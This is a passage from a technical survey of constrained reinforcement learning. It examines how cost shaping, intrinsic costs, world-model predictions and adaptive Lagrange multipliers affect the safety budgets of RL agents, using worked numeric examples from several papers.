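where the average is over the policy's actions and the next states. The 2018 paper has no discount factor and assumes that every episode ends. The discounted form is from Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*.

Moving L(s) to the left gives E[c(s) + γL(s′) − L(s)] ≤ 0. The expression in brackets is the cost shaped with the potential Φ = L, so the condition requires the shaped cost to be at most zero on average in every state. The total shaped cost is then at most zero too, and by the shaped cost identity J_C(π) ≤ L(s0) ≤ d. Chow and colleagues reach the same conclusion by applying their inequality repeatedly. The derivation through shaping is not in their papers, but it shows where the caution comes from. The potential changes nothing by itself, but the condition is stricter than a budget because a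 policy cannot offset a positive average in one state with a negative average in another.

The condition can therefore exclude good policies. In the running example, the potential has L(s0) = 2 and L(h) = 10. The shaped cost in h is 0, which satisfies the condition. At s0 the shaped cost is 7 for the short route and −2 for the long one, so the condition is 7p − 2(1 − p) ≤ 0, or p ≤ 2/9. The best policy that satisfies it earns 6.89 at a real cost of 2. The true optimum, p = 1/3, is within the budget but violates the condition. Raising L(s0) to 3 would allow it.

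A designer thus needs an L that does not rule out too many policies. Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that is known to meet the budget. The baseline's expected future cost is a valid L but is often too restrictive to be useful. If the baseline always takes the long route, for example, this L is zero at s0 and rules out the short route completely. They therefore add an auxiliary cost ε to each step to spread the baseline's unused budget across the episode, and define L as the baseline's expected future cost with ε included. In the simplest version, ε is a constant equal to the unused budget divided by the expected episode length.

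Suppose the long route in the running example, like the short one, passes through one state on the way to the goal. The discounted length of an episode is then 1.9 steps, and ε = 3/1.9 ≈ 1.58. The resulting L allows the short route with probability 0.18. That policy becomes the next baseline, and a second round raises the probability to 0.26 and a third to 0.30. The probability approaches 1/3 from below, so every policy in the sequence is within the budget.

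For known environments, Chow and colleagues prove that each round of their policy iteration keeps the agent within the budget and never makes its performance worse. They also prove that the acceptable policies include an optimal one if the baseline is close enough to optimal. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to check because the optimal policy is unknown. It is also very strict. In their main test problem, with episodes of up to 200 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and a limit of 5, the baseline's action probabilities could differ from the optimal policy's by no more than about 0.00006 in any state. The optimality guarantee is therefore of little use for a realistic baseline, though the safety guarantee is useful in practice.

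The test problem was a 25-by-25 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal and incurred a cost of 1 whenever it was on an obstacle. When the environment was known, the new policy iteration stayed within the budget and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 0.5. Four older methods that replace the budget with stricter conditions also stayed within it but hardly improved on the cautious starting policy. Lagrangian methods came close to the optimum in most settings but began to violate the constraint as obstacles became denser.

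Chow and colleagues also tested versions that learned from experience with neural networks. These versions started from a random policy, so they had no safe baseline at first, but once they found a safe policy, their later policies remained safe. The guarantee does not carry over to these versions, because a learned L may violate the condition in states where its estimates are poor. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) still lists this and changes in the states that the agent encounters as the main open problems for Lyapunov methods.

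### A potential without refunds

Some tasks allow no violations. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) found that CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO both failed to eliminate violations in Safety Gym when the cost limit was zero. But with a limit of 0.5, their average cost fell to about 0.5.

He et al. first tried cost limits below zero. At −0.1, CPO had almost no violations, and at −1 it had none, but its reward dropped sharply. A negative limit is impossible to meet when costs are never negative, so CPO stopped optimizing reward and only reduced cost. The same limits made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

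They then tried a dense cost. With D(s) as the distance from the robot to the nearest hazard, the cost of a move from s to s′ was

max(D(s) − D(s′), 0).

This cost is a potential difference with the negative values removed. Let Φ = −D, where D is the distance to the nearest hazard, so the potential rises as the robot approaches a hazard. Without discounting, the shaping term Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals D(s) − D(s′). If the robot moves from 3 metres away to 1 metre away and back again, this term adds 2 and then subtracts 2. Clipping it at zero removes the subtraction. After ten such trips, the robot has accumulated a cost of 20 without touching anything. A cost limit of zero forbids it from ever moving closer to its nearest hazard.

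Clipping a shaping term removes its refunds, which is the same as adding a non-negative extra cost to the ordinary term. Adding the clipped term to the original cost therefore gives the one-sided guarantee. In the running example, the shaping terms were 7 for entering h, −10 for leaving it and −2 for taking the long route. Clipping leaves only the 7. The short route then costs 7 + 9 = 16 and the long one 0, so with a limit of 3 the agent takes the short route with probability 3/16. Its expected return is 6.75 and its expected real cost is 1.69.

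With the clipped cost, CPO soon learned a policy without violations, but its reward suffered badly, while PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward. He and colleagues conclude that a cost function that suits one algorithm may harm another. A cruder cost of 1 for every step that did not increase the distance to the nearest hazard gave similar safety but severely reduced the reward of both algorithms.

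He and colleagues also tested the difference without clipping, and neither algorithm reduced its violations to zero. They attribute this to negative costs, which they say make a zero limit meaningless in most situations, and conclude that a cost function must be non-negative. Their experiment does not support a conclusion that general, because their cost contains only the change in distance, not the original cost of a violation. Over an episode, this cost sums to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a limit of zero only requires the robot to finish no closer to a hazard than it began. A fair test of potential-based shaping would have added the difference to the violation cost and adjusted the limit.

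Since none of their hand-made costs gave both safety and a good reward, He and colleagues searched for one automatically. A neural network with 41 parameters took the robot's readings of nearby hazards and produced a non-negative cost, which they added to the original. They generated 50 such networks at random and trained both algorithms with each. They then randomly changed the 10% of networks with the fewest real violations to produce the next generation. Once more than 10% of the networks had eliminated violations, they chose among those by reward.

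The best cost function, found with a simple point-shaped robot, also worked for other tasks and obstacles. Both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached zero violations with the point robot and with a wheeled one. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian did, because CPO failed to learn the task at all. The reward was usually lower than without the extra cost. A map of the learned cost shows that it penalizes the robot for being next to a hazard, much like a safety margin a designer might draw by hand. A hand-tuned margin of three times the basic size also eliminated violations but earned much less reward.

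The one-sided guarantee does not explain this success. It applies only when the combined cost meets the limit of zero, and neither algorithm achieved that, even though the original cost did reach zero. More likely, the extra cost kept steering the agent away from hazards after real violations had become too rare to do so. The original cost still mattered, because training on the learned cost alone left some violations.

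### Why cost estimates come out too low

A margin is most useful if critics tend to underestimate cost, and Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that they do in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. When a policy is over its budget, the algorithm favors actions with low estimated costs, so it tends to pick those whose estimates are too low. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 4 three times out of four and 6 otherwise, so it averages 4.5. The critic then uses such estimates to compute the costs of earlier states, which spreads the error.

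Ordinary reinforcement learning has the opposite problem, since an agent that seeks high rewards tends to overestimate them. Underestimating costs makes dangerous actions look safe. The theoretical argument applies to updates that reduce cost, which happen mainly when the policy is over its budget.

Gao and colleagues checked the bias in CPO and PID Lagrangian by comparing the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. PID Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier according to how far the cost exceeds the limit, how long it has done so and how fast it is rising. Both methods consistently and substantially underestimated costs during training in several environments.

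Their remedy, called MICE, adds an intrinsic cost c^I that is high when the agent is in a state similar to one where it recently incurred a cost. The algorithm stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited, in a compressed form. It then compares the current state with the ten nearest stored ones. Each comparison gives a similarity of

ξ / (l² + ξ), with ξ = 0.001,

where l is the distance between the two compressed states. The similarity is 1 for identical states and falls to about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. The intrinsic cost is the square root of the ten similarities added together, which the algorithm then rescales. The critic learns from c + βc^I in place of c, where c is the original cost and β sets the strength of the correction.

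The factor β depends on the critic's last error. If Q_n is the estimate after n updates, Q* is the correct value and α is the learning rate, the rule is

β′ = max{γⁿ(β_n − α(Q_n − Q*)/c^I), 0}.

The term in brackets rises when the estimate is too low and falls when it is too high. Since Q* is unknown, the algorithm replaces it with the discounted cost it observes in runs of the current policy. With β_n = 1, α = 0.1, c^I = 0.5 and an estimate 2 too low, the term in brackets is 1.4.

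The factor γⁿ then shrinks the result. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the same error gives a β′ of 1.39 after one update and 0.51 after 100. After 1,000 updates, γⁿ is about 0.00004. The correction therefore fades even if the critic still underestimates the cost.

The paper's convergence theorem depends on this fading, because the proof requires βc^I to go to zero and γⁿ ensures that it does. Gao and colleagues prove that the critic's estimates converge to the optimal values of the original cost, provided that the environment is finite, the critic stores its estimates in a table and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The extra cost therefore does no lasting harm under these conditions, but the theorem does not show that the correction lasts as long as the bias does. It also does not cover the neural networks used in the experiments.

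A second theorem limits how far one policy update can exceed the budget:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d − I + √(2φ)γε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here φ is the largest change in policy that the update allows, I is the expected discounted total of βc^I, and ε_C is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, relative to the old policy. CPO has the same bound without I, so the extra cost makes the bound tighter. The improvement may be small compared with the last term. With the paper's settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that term is 1,400 times ε_C, so even an ε_C of 0.1 would allow the cost to exceed a limit of 25 by 140. The proof also has a gap, because the theorem defines I for runs of the new policy, but the proof calculates it over the states that the old policy visits.

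The experiments provide the stronger evidence. Gao and colleagues trained agents on four Safety Gym navigation tasks and on four simulated robots with a speed limit, for 10 million steps with six random seeds each and a cost limit of 25. MICE violated the constraints much less than PID Lagrangian and CUP did, with a similar or better return. On the robots with a speed limit, it stayed within the budget throughout training. Sauté and Simmer, which aim for no violations at all, were about as safe as MICE but earned less reward.

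MICE also brought the gap between estimated and real costs close to zero. A simpler remedy is to train two critics and use the higher estimate, whereas a standard technique for rewards uses the lower one. In two navigation tasks, this method reduced the bias but did not remove it, and MICE kept to the constraint better.

Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The return fell in each case, and the agent violated the constraint more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. Constants may work badly because they lower the effective budget without indicating which states are dangerous. For example, over an endless run at γ = 0.99, an extra 3 per step would add 300 to a total with a limit of 25, so no policy could meet the limit.

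### Lost reward and a drifting budget

Raising the cost has drawbacks even when it works. The agent gives up reward to avoid costs that it would never have incurred, and the effective limit on real cost is no longer the one the designer wrote down. How far the two limits differ depends on the environment. In the running example, an extra cost of 2 lowered the real cost from 3 to 2.45. Suppose the budget stays the same but there is also a third route, which passes safely beside the hazard and earns 8 at no cost. Without the extra cost, the agent would take the short route with probability 1/3 and the new route otherwise, for a return of 8.67. If coming near the hazard costs an extra 2 on both of these routes, the probability of the short route falls to 1/9, the return to 8.22 and the real cost to 1, which is only a third of the budget.

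The meaning of a cost limit can also change during training. CPO's Δ depends on a network that the algorithm keeps updating, and the intrinsic cost in MICE depends on a memory and a β that both change. A limit of 25 may therefore allow a different amount of real cost early in training than it does later.

Mistaken caution may also last longer than mistaken confidence. An agent will discover the cost of a state it wrongly believes is safe when it visits, but it will stay away from a state it wrongly believes is dangerous and learn nothing new about it. Gao and colleagues see a benefit in this avoidance, because it keeps overestimates from spreading to other states. But their convergence theorem assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which a cautious agent avoids doing.

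Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, criticise methods that penalise only the costs incurred so far, because these underestimate violations that are about to happen. Their own method adds a critic's estimate of future cost, but keeps that estimate low by penalising large values during training and capping them at the cost limit when it adjusts the reward. The penalty is λ times the square of the estimate, added to the squared error, so the estimate that minimises the loss is the target divided by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.1, for example, a target of 10 gives an estimate of about 9.1. Zhang and Guo accept this underestimation so that the agent continues to explore, whereas Gao and colleagues regard such underestimates as a main cause of violations.

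Defenders of extra costs can reply that a margin requires some loss of reward, and that extra costs should be compared with other ways of getting one. Costs aimed at dangerous states do well in that comparison. The cost function that He and colleagues found avoided violations as well as a wide hand-tuned margin did, and it earned more reward. Lowering the limit ruined CPO's reward and did not help PPO-Lagrangian. A cost based on remembered danger also did better than the constants that Gao and colleagues tried. All of this evidence comes from simulations, mostly in the same family of tasks.

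Drift is easier to control if the designer keeps the original cost separate. He and colleagues did so when they selected cost functions by real violations, and MICE does so when it corrects its critic with observed costs. A designer can also combine the two kinds of shaping, using a potential to make the signal denser and a separate Δ to provide the margin. With the limit set to d − E[Φ(s0)], the potential cancels from both sides, which leaves

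J_C(π) + E[Δ_0 + γΔ_1 + γ²Δ_2 + …] ≤ d.

The margin is then exactly the expected discounted total of Δ, and the designer can record it during training alongside the original cost.

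## The case for judging constraints only on the measured cost

A simpler rule is to keep the original cost separate, change the training signals freely, and compare only the measured cost with the budget. Measured cost is the original cost recorded in real episodes, with nothing added and nothing predicted by a model. In the running example, a limit of 3 then always means 3 units of real cost, whatever potential, penalty or prediction the agent learns from.

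### Shaping only the reward

The easiest way to follow the rule is to shape the reward and leave the cost alone. The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d then uses only the measured cost, so the feasible set does not change. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same E[Φ(s0)], so the best policy in that set is still the best. With a reward potential of Φ(s0) = 5, the return in the running example changes from 6 + 4p to 1 + 4p. The constraint is still 9p ≤ 3 and the best choice is still p = 1/3. The budget needs no shift, and the multiplier stays at 4/9 because an extra unit of budget raises the best achievable return by the same amount as before.

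The corollary in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* covers this case, but the paper proves it only by citing the 1999 theorem. As usually stated, that theorem concerns the best policy overall, which often exceeds the budget in a CMDP. The corollary depends on the stronger fact that shaping preserves the gaps in value between all policies, which the cancellation argument proves.

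The paper applies the corollary to a cart that must carry an upright pole to a target and pass under a hanging obstacle on the way, which it can do only by tilting the pole. Each safety requirement, such as not hitting the obstacle, becomes a cost of 1 when the cart violates it, with a limit on the discounted total. The potential contains only the target and comfort requirements. Each has a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means satisfied, and for this task the potential is

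Φ(s) = target score + target score × comfort score.

Halfway to the target, a perfectly balanced pole adds 0.5 to the potential. At the target it adds 1.

The paper does not discuss a side effect of this design. The original reward is given only for being at the target, and shaping preserves the optimal policies, so the comfort requirement can guide learning but cannot make a smoother policy optimal. A designer who wants comfort for its own sake has to include it in the original reward or in a constraint.

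The corollary also depends on how episodes end. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the 1999 result requires an infinite horizon or an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. The cart's episodes end in such a state after a violation, a timeout or a success. If training stops there, that state's potential must be zero, a condition the corollary omits.

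A bonus that is not potential-based can also be harmless if it is temporary. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reviews PIES, an algorithm that shrinks the added reward to zero by the end of training. Applying PIES to the reward of a CMDP would also leave the budget unchanged.

Shaping the reward does nothing for the cost critic, however.

### Imagined cost for the policy, real cost for the multiplier

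A world model can give the critic more to learn from. It is a learned simulator of the environment, and an agent can practise in it without causing real harm. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, use one to train teams of agents that share a cost budget. Their method, CA-MAMBA, adds cost prediction to an existing multi-agent world model called MAMBA. The policy learns from imagined runs with 14 steps of predicted reward and cost, while the multiplier depends only on real episodes:

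λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)).

Here C is the undiscounted cost of the real episode that just finished. The algorithm applies this step four times per episode with α = 0.00001, so each unit of cost above the limit raises λ by 0.00004.

CA-MAMBA takes its cost prediction from *SafeDreamer* (2023), a single-agent method. According to Shmueli and Shperberg, SafeDreamer adjusts its multiplier based on the imagined cost when it trains a policy in imagination. The agent then meets its budget inside the model, but its real cost depends on the model's accuracy.

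Shmueli and Shperberg derive an exact formula for the difference. Run the same policy for H steps in the real system and in the model, from the same distribution of start states. The real discounted cost minus the imagined one is

Σ γ^t (B_c(t) + γB_V(t)), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1.

B_c(t) is the average error in the predicted cost of step t. B_V(t) is the average error from predicting the wrong next state, measured by how much that mistake changes the model's estimate of the remaining cost. Both averages are over the situations the real system visits, and errors of opposite sign cancel. The proof, like that of the 1999 theorem, adds up differences whose intermediate terms cancel.

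Suppose a model of the running example predicts a cost of 8 for leaving the hazard state h, when the true cost is 10, and predicts that the short route leads to h 90% of the time, when it always does. For the policy with p = 1/3, the real cost is 3 and the imagined cost is 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 × 1/3 = 2.16. The wrong transition accounts for 0.24 of the gap and the wrong cost for 0.60. An agent that kept its imagined cost at 3 would choose p = 0.46, with a real cost of about 4.2.

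One remedy would be a safety margin based on bounds for the two errors. With CA-MAMBA's settings, the margin is 13.1 times the bound on the cost error plus 83.2 times the bound on the transition error. The second term also scales with the largest possible cost per step. The transition error is a difference in probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. Once its bound exceeds 0.16, the margin is larger than any gap a model could produce, and the only upper estimates available from the training logs were far above 0.16. Shmueli and Shperberg conclude that nobody can compute a useful margin for these tasks.

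In approximate measurements, the model predicted less than the real cost in 17 of 18 runs. The shortfall averaged 33% of the real cost in a StarCraft battle and 35% on a simulated two-legged robot, although the three robot runs ranged from 4% to 68%. In the StarCraft battle, the predicted costs of single steps were off by less than 1%, which suggests that the predicted transitions were the main problem. Gao and colleagues found errors in the same direction in critics trained without a world model.

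### Which model errors a real-cost multiplier can correct

A multiplier that is updated from measured cost does not have this bias, but the model still determines which actions the policy step favours. Some model errors do no harm in that step. CA-MAMBA rescales the cost advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before weighing them against the reward advantages. If the model predicts every cost at two thirds of its true size, and the critic has adjusted, the rescaled advantages are the same as with correct predictions. The flawed model in the running example is also harmless, because the agent has a choice only at s0, where the model shrinks both cost advantages to 72% of their true size.

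By the same reasoning, a designer could shape the predicted cost with a potential and leave d unchanged, because the multiplier's update does not use the shaped total. Errors that vary by state are more serious, since they change which actions the policy step favours.

A short argument shows what the multiplier guarantees. Each episode raises λ by at least 0.00004 × (C − d), because cutting λ off at zero can only increase it. Adding this up over K episodes gives

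average of (C − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (0.00004 K).

If λ levels off, the right side goes to zero, so the long-run average cost meets the limit. This holds regardless of the model's errors, but the argument doesn't prove that λ levels off.

Shmueli and Shperberg give an example in which raising λ does not make the agent meet its budget. The agent acts once and has a budget of 0. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The model has never recorded the harm, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The imagined value is therefore 1 for the unsafe action and 0 for the safe action, whatever the value of λ. The agent keeps choosing the unsafe action and λ grows forever, because multiplying a predicted cost of 0 by a larger λ still gives a penalty of 0.

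If the designer adds a cost of 0.5 to the unsafe action, its imagined value becomes 1 − 0.5λ, and the agent switches to the safe action once λ exceeds 2. A designer can therefore change the predicted cost on purpose and still judge the constraint on measured cost. A potential would not help here, because both actions start in the same state and end the episode, so shaping changes their predicted costs by the same amount.

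### What CA-MAMBA achieved and which limits it missed

Shmueli and Shperberg tested CA-MAMBA on 12 StarCraft battles with two cost limits each. Each lost unit costs 1, and if the battle ends with enemies still alive, the surviving units usually count as lost too. After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than two constrained methods without a world model in 23 of the 24 cases, and it won more often in 22. The stronger of those two methods, MAPPO-Lagrangian, typically needed 10 to 20 times as many interactions to match it on both measures. With 50 times as many, MAPPO-Lagrangian did better on both in 18 cases.

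But CA-MAMBA often missed its limits. It met none of the twelve limits of zero and only five of the twelve higher ones, while MAPPO-Lagrangian met eight of the higher ones after 5 million interactions.

In the second benchmark, three simulated robots incur a cost while they exceed a speed limit. With a cost limit of 25, CA-MAMBA ended within the limit on all three and earned 2.8 to 12 times the reward of its rivals, which had hardly learned to move. Its cost did exceed the limit during training. On one four-legged robot, it reached 83 after 800,000 interactions before falling to 17 at 1 million. CA-MAMBA missed much tighter limits of 0.2, 1 and 5, with final costs of 24.3, 2.5 and 18.2. MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three, using ten times as many interactions.

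Shmueli and Shperberg tested whether the model or the multiplier was responsible by comparing several ways of setting λ on the StarCraft battle 8m and the two-legged robot HalfCheetah. At λ = 1, the policy step gives cost and reward advantages equal weight. The table lists the mean and standard deviation of final cost over three runs. HalfCheetah had two sets of runs at λ = 1.

| How λ is set | 8m, limit 0 | HalfCheetah, limit 5 | HalfCheetah, limit 25 |
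|---|---|---|---|
| From measured cost | 2.05 ± 0.42 | 18.2 ± 15.9 | 16.6 ± 2.0 |
| From imagined cost | 2.49 ± 0.43 | 29.1 ± 48.0 | 87.0 ± 75.0 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 ± 0.20 | 0.6 ± 0.3 and 2.4 ± 2.1 | 2.7 ± 1.4 and 1.2 ± 2.1 |
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 ± 0.95 | 474 ± 318 | 400 ± 381 |

The model's predictions were good enough to reduce cost. On 8m, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the cost by two thirds and raised the share of battles won from 63% to 97%. The main problem was that the learned λ rose too slowly, reaching only 0.54 on 8m by the end of training. It rose by 0.00004 per unit of excess cost, so reaching 0.54 took about 13,500 units of real cost, and reaching 1 would have taken about 25,000.

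The experiments comparing measured and imagined cost are less clear. The average cost was lower with measured cost in all three settings, but the spreads were wide. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 5, two of the three runs with imagined cost ended within the limit, compared with one of three with measured cost. The formula for the gap is a stronger argument for measured cost than these experiments are.

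A fixed λ of 1 beat both rules when the limit was tight, but it does not depend on d. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, it lost 10% of the reward in one set of runs and 25% in the other by avoiding costs that the budget allowed. A fixed λ can also be far too high. At λ = 5 on 8m, the agents learned to avoid combat, won no battles and incurred the full cost of 8.

### Adding the cost so far to the state

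An agent can also use measured cost when it chooses its actions. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add the exact cost incurred so far in the episode to the agent's state. The agent can then take a risk early and become cautious once it has used most of the budget. They published a revised version as *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*.

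Their method replaces the constraint with a penalty on runs that exceed the limit. For a run with reward R and undiscounted cost D, the agent receives

R if D ≤ d, and R − λD if D > d.

The agent receives no penalty until a step takes its total cost over d. The penalty at that step is λ times the total so far, and at each later step it is λ times the new cost. A Lagrangian method instead penalizes every run by λD, including runs that stay within the limit.

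Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cost limit of 4. One route earns 8 at a cost of 5, and another earns 3 at a cost of 3. With their penalty, the agent compares 8 − 5λ with 3 and switches to the second route once λ exceeds 1. With a Lagrangian method, it compares 8 − 5λ with 3 − 3λ and switches only once λ exceeds 2.5.

They prove that a high enough λ always leads to a policy whose expected cost meets the limit. It is sufficient that λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ)/φ*, where Ψ* is the best return without a limit and Ψ is the best return for a policy that stays within the limit in every run. φ* is the limit minus the largest expected cost that any policy can accumulate in runs within the limit. In the example, the bound is (8 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 5, although anything above 1 is enough. If some policy uses exactly the whole budget in every run, φ* is zero and the theorem gives no finite λ.

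The theorem guarantees that the policy meets the limit, but a better policy may also meet it. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 4. Without randomising, the agent can earn 8 by taking the costly route, which breaks the limit, or 3 by staying within it. Taking the costly route half the time would earn 5.5 and still meet the limit, but no λ makes that policy the only optimal one, because Szepesvári's objection to fixed multipliers applies here too.

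The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP with a larger state, so by the 1999 theorem a designer may shape its reward with a potential that depends on both the original state and the cost so far, provided that the potential is zero when the episode ends. For example, the potential could fall as the remaining budget shrinks, and the limit would not need to change. Jiang and colleagues do not try this. Shaping the cost itself would not suit their method, which assumes that costs are never negative. If shaping made some costs negative, a run could exceed the limit, incur the penalty and then drop back below the limit.

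They built two algorithms on this idea. Safe DQN uses only the penalty and does not estimate future cost. Safe SAC also estimates future cost, adds it to the exact cost so far, and allows only actions for which the sum is within the limit, so it does not judge constraints only on measured cost.

Safe DQN and Safe SAC both met an expected-cost limit of 2 in a grid world where stepping into a pit cost between 1 and 1.5. The Lyapunov method of Chow and colleagues earned more reward there, but its cost was more than twice the limit. On harder tasks, Safe DQN, which used only measured cost, was less reliable than Safe SAC. Jiang and colleagues report that Safe DQN always met the limit in a task with a puddle to avoid but never reached the goal, and that it failed to complete a task in which a car merges into traffic. They attribute the second failure to the size of the enlarged state space. Safe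 SAC did well on both tasks, and in two robot navigation tasks with a limit of 15 it earned the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. The penalty also needs tuning for each environment, and in the grid world a λ of 0.001 had almost no effect.

### Sparse, noisy and late

Critics can object that measured cost is noisy as well as sparse. In the running example with p = 1/3, a single episode costs either 0 or 9, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.2. Even an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.42.

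A defender can answer that sparseness matters less when the measured cost only sets the multiplier, because the policy still learns from dense predictions or a shaped signal. Noise also averages out over many episodes, whereas a model that underestimates cost by a third stays wrong however many imagined runs the agent makes. But averaging takes time. CA-MAMBA adjusts λ after every episode and relies on small steps to smooth out the noise, which is why λ rose so slowly. With steps ten times larger, the HalfCheetah agent met its cost limit of 5, with a cost of 4.6, but its reward fell by 25%. With a limit of 25, which the agent had already met, the larger steps reduced its reward by 55%.

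The most serious objection is that cost is measured only after the harm has occurred. Shmueli and Shperberg report evidence on both sides for one of the four-legged robots. CA-MAMBA accumulated a cost of about 23,000 in 1 million interactions. MACPO, the weaker of the two methods compared with it, accumulated 93,000 in 10 million and still ended with a worse policy. Over the first million interactions, however, MACPO hardly ever exceeded the limit, while CA-MAMBA exceeded it by a total of about 14,500, mostly while λ was still rising.

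Starting with a higher λ is one way to reduce the early harm. In three HalfCheetah runs where λ started at 1 and was then adjusted based on measured cost, the final cost averaged 4.0 with a limit of 5, and two of the runs met the limit.

A designer can also check a new policy against old measurements before using it. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* does this by weighting each recorded episode by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy. Suppose the current policy in the running example takes the short route with probability 1/3 and the new one would take it with probability 1/2. Each recorded run on the short route then counts 1.5 times, so the estimated cost is 1/3 × 1.5 × 9 = 4.5, and the designer can reject the new policy without running it. The method computes an upper confidence bound on this estimate and releases the policy only if the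 bound is below a threshold, such as the current policy's cost. In a pole-balancing task with a learning rate set too high, an ordinary algorithm's cost varied widely between updates, while the checked algorithm's cost fell almost steadily. With a well-chosen learning rate, the check slowed learning.

The check is weakest for rare harm. Its confidence bound is computed from the spread of the recorded costs and assumes that their average is roughly normally distributed. If a violation occurs in 1% of episodes, 50 recorded episodes contain none about 60% of the time. The estimate, the spread and the bound are then all zero, and any new policy passes the check. Shmueli and Shperberg accept that a system that cannot tolerate a single violation also needs a shield, which must evaluate each action by its predicted cost.

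## Whether the budget moves with the shaping: Lagrangian and trust-region methods

Shaping the cost with a potential Φ lowers every policy's expected total by E[Φ(s0)]. The algorithm determines whether the designer must lower the limit to match. Some algorithms never compare cost with a limit. Most compare the two only when they update the multiplier, and a few also do so when they update the policy.

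### A fixed price on cost

An agent with a fixed multiplier λ maximises J_R − λJ_C. Shaping the cost adds the same amount, λE[Φ(s0)], to this objective for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. In the running example at λ = 4/9, the objective rises by 0.89 for every p. Training does not use the limit d, so there is no limit to shift. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) makes a similar point about the limit: for fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian equals the average penalised reward up to a constant that does not depend on the policy.

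This invariance has limited use because a fixed penalty is not adjusted to reach any particular cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle with several fixed penalties. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar result with a fixed bonus for gentle thruster commands. For one vehicle that had to hover in place, the bonus raised power use from 1,908 to 2,029 watts. An adaptive multiplier with a power budget cut it to 751 watts, but the share of successful episodes fell from 71% to 56%.

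### An adaptive multiplier

An adaptive multiplier depends on the level of cost. If the algorithm uses the shaped cost, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C′ − d)),

where α is the step size. At a positive value, λ can settle only where J_C′ = d. By the shaped cost identity, the real cost is then

J_C = d + E[Φ(s0)].

In the running example, with Φ(s0) = 2 and the limit left at 3, training therefore settles at p = 5/9, with a real cost of 5 and a return of 8.22.

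The multiplier is still 4/9 because it equals the return gained per extra unit of budget, a standard result that *CLAUSE* (2025) states for CMDPs in general. In the running example, the best return for a budget d between 0 and 9 is 6 + 4d/9, so the slope is 4/9 throughout. The two extra units of real cost therefore raise the return by 0.89 without changing the multiplier. To a designer who monitors only the training signals, training appears to have succeeded, because the multiplier is stable, the shaped cost is exactly at the limit and the return is higher.

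In other environments λ may fall. Suppose there is also a middle route that earns 9 at a cost of 4. The correct multiplier is then 0.75 for a budget of 3 and 0.2 for a budget of 5. A low multiplier normally means that the limit reduces the agent's reward only slightly, so the drop also looks like an improvement. If Φ(s0) is above 6, the effective budget exceeds 9, λ falls to zero and the agent always takes the short route.

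An error in the other direction can be easier to notice. If Φ(s0) is −4, every policy has a shaped cost of at least 4, so none can meet the limit of 3, and λ grows without bound.

Better multiplier updates may bring the cost to its target more smoothly, but the target is still wrong if the cost is shaped and the limit isn't shifted to match. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, introduced the PID update because the usual one, which only adds up past violations, makes the cost overshoot and oscillate. A fixed shaping offset cancels out of the PID update's rate-of-change term but not out of its terms for current and past violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates disturbances to the cost, and includes the PID and ordinary updates as special cases.

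Researchers do adjust limits when an approximation changes the costs. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study agents that cannot observe the full state and remember only their last l actions and the accompanying observations. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, forgetting the rest changes a policy's discounted cost by at most

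δ = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²,

where κ measures how quickly old observations lose their relevance. Lowering the limit by δ ensures that any policy within the new limit also meets the original one. At γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, δ is about 0.2 for l = 10 but 6.25 for l = 5, when the largest possible total is 10. Zaccaria and colleagues must subtract a worst case, which can rule out good policies. With a potential, the designer knows the exact change, so the matching shift rules out none.

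### Where the multiplier gets its number

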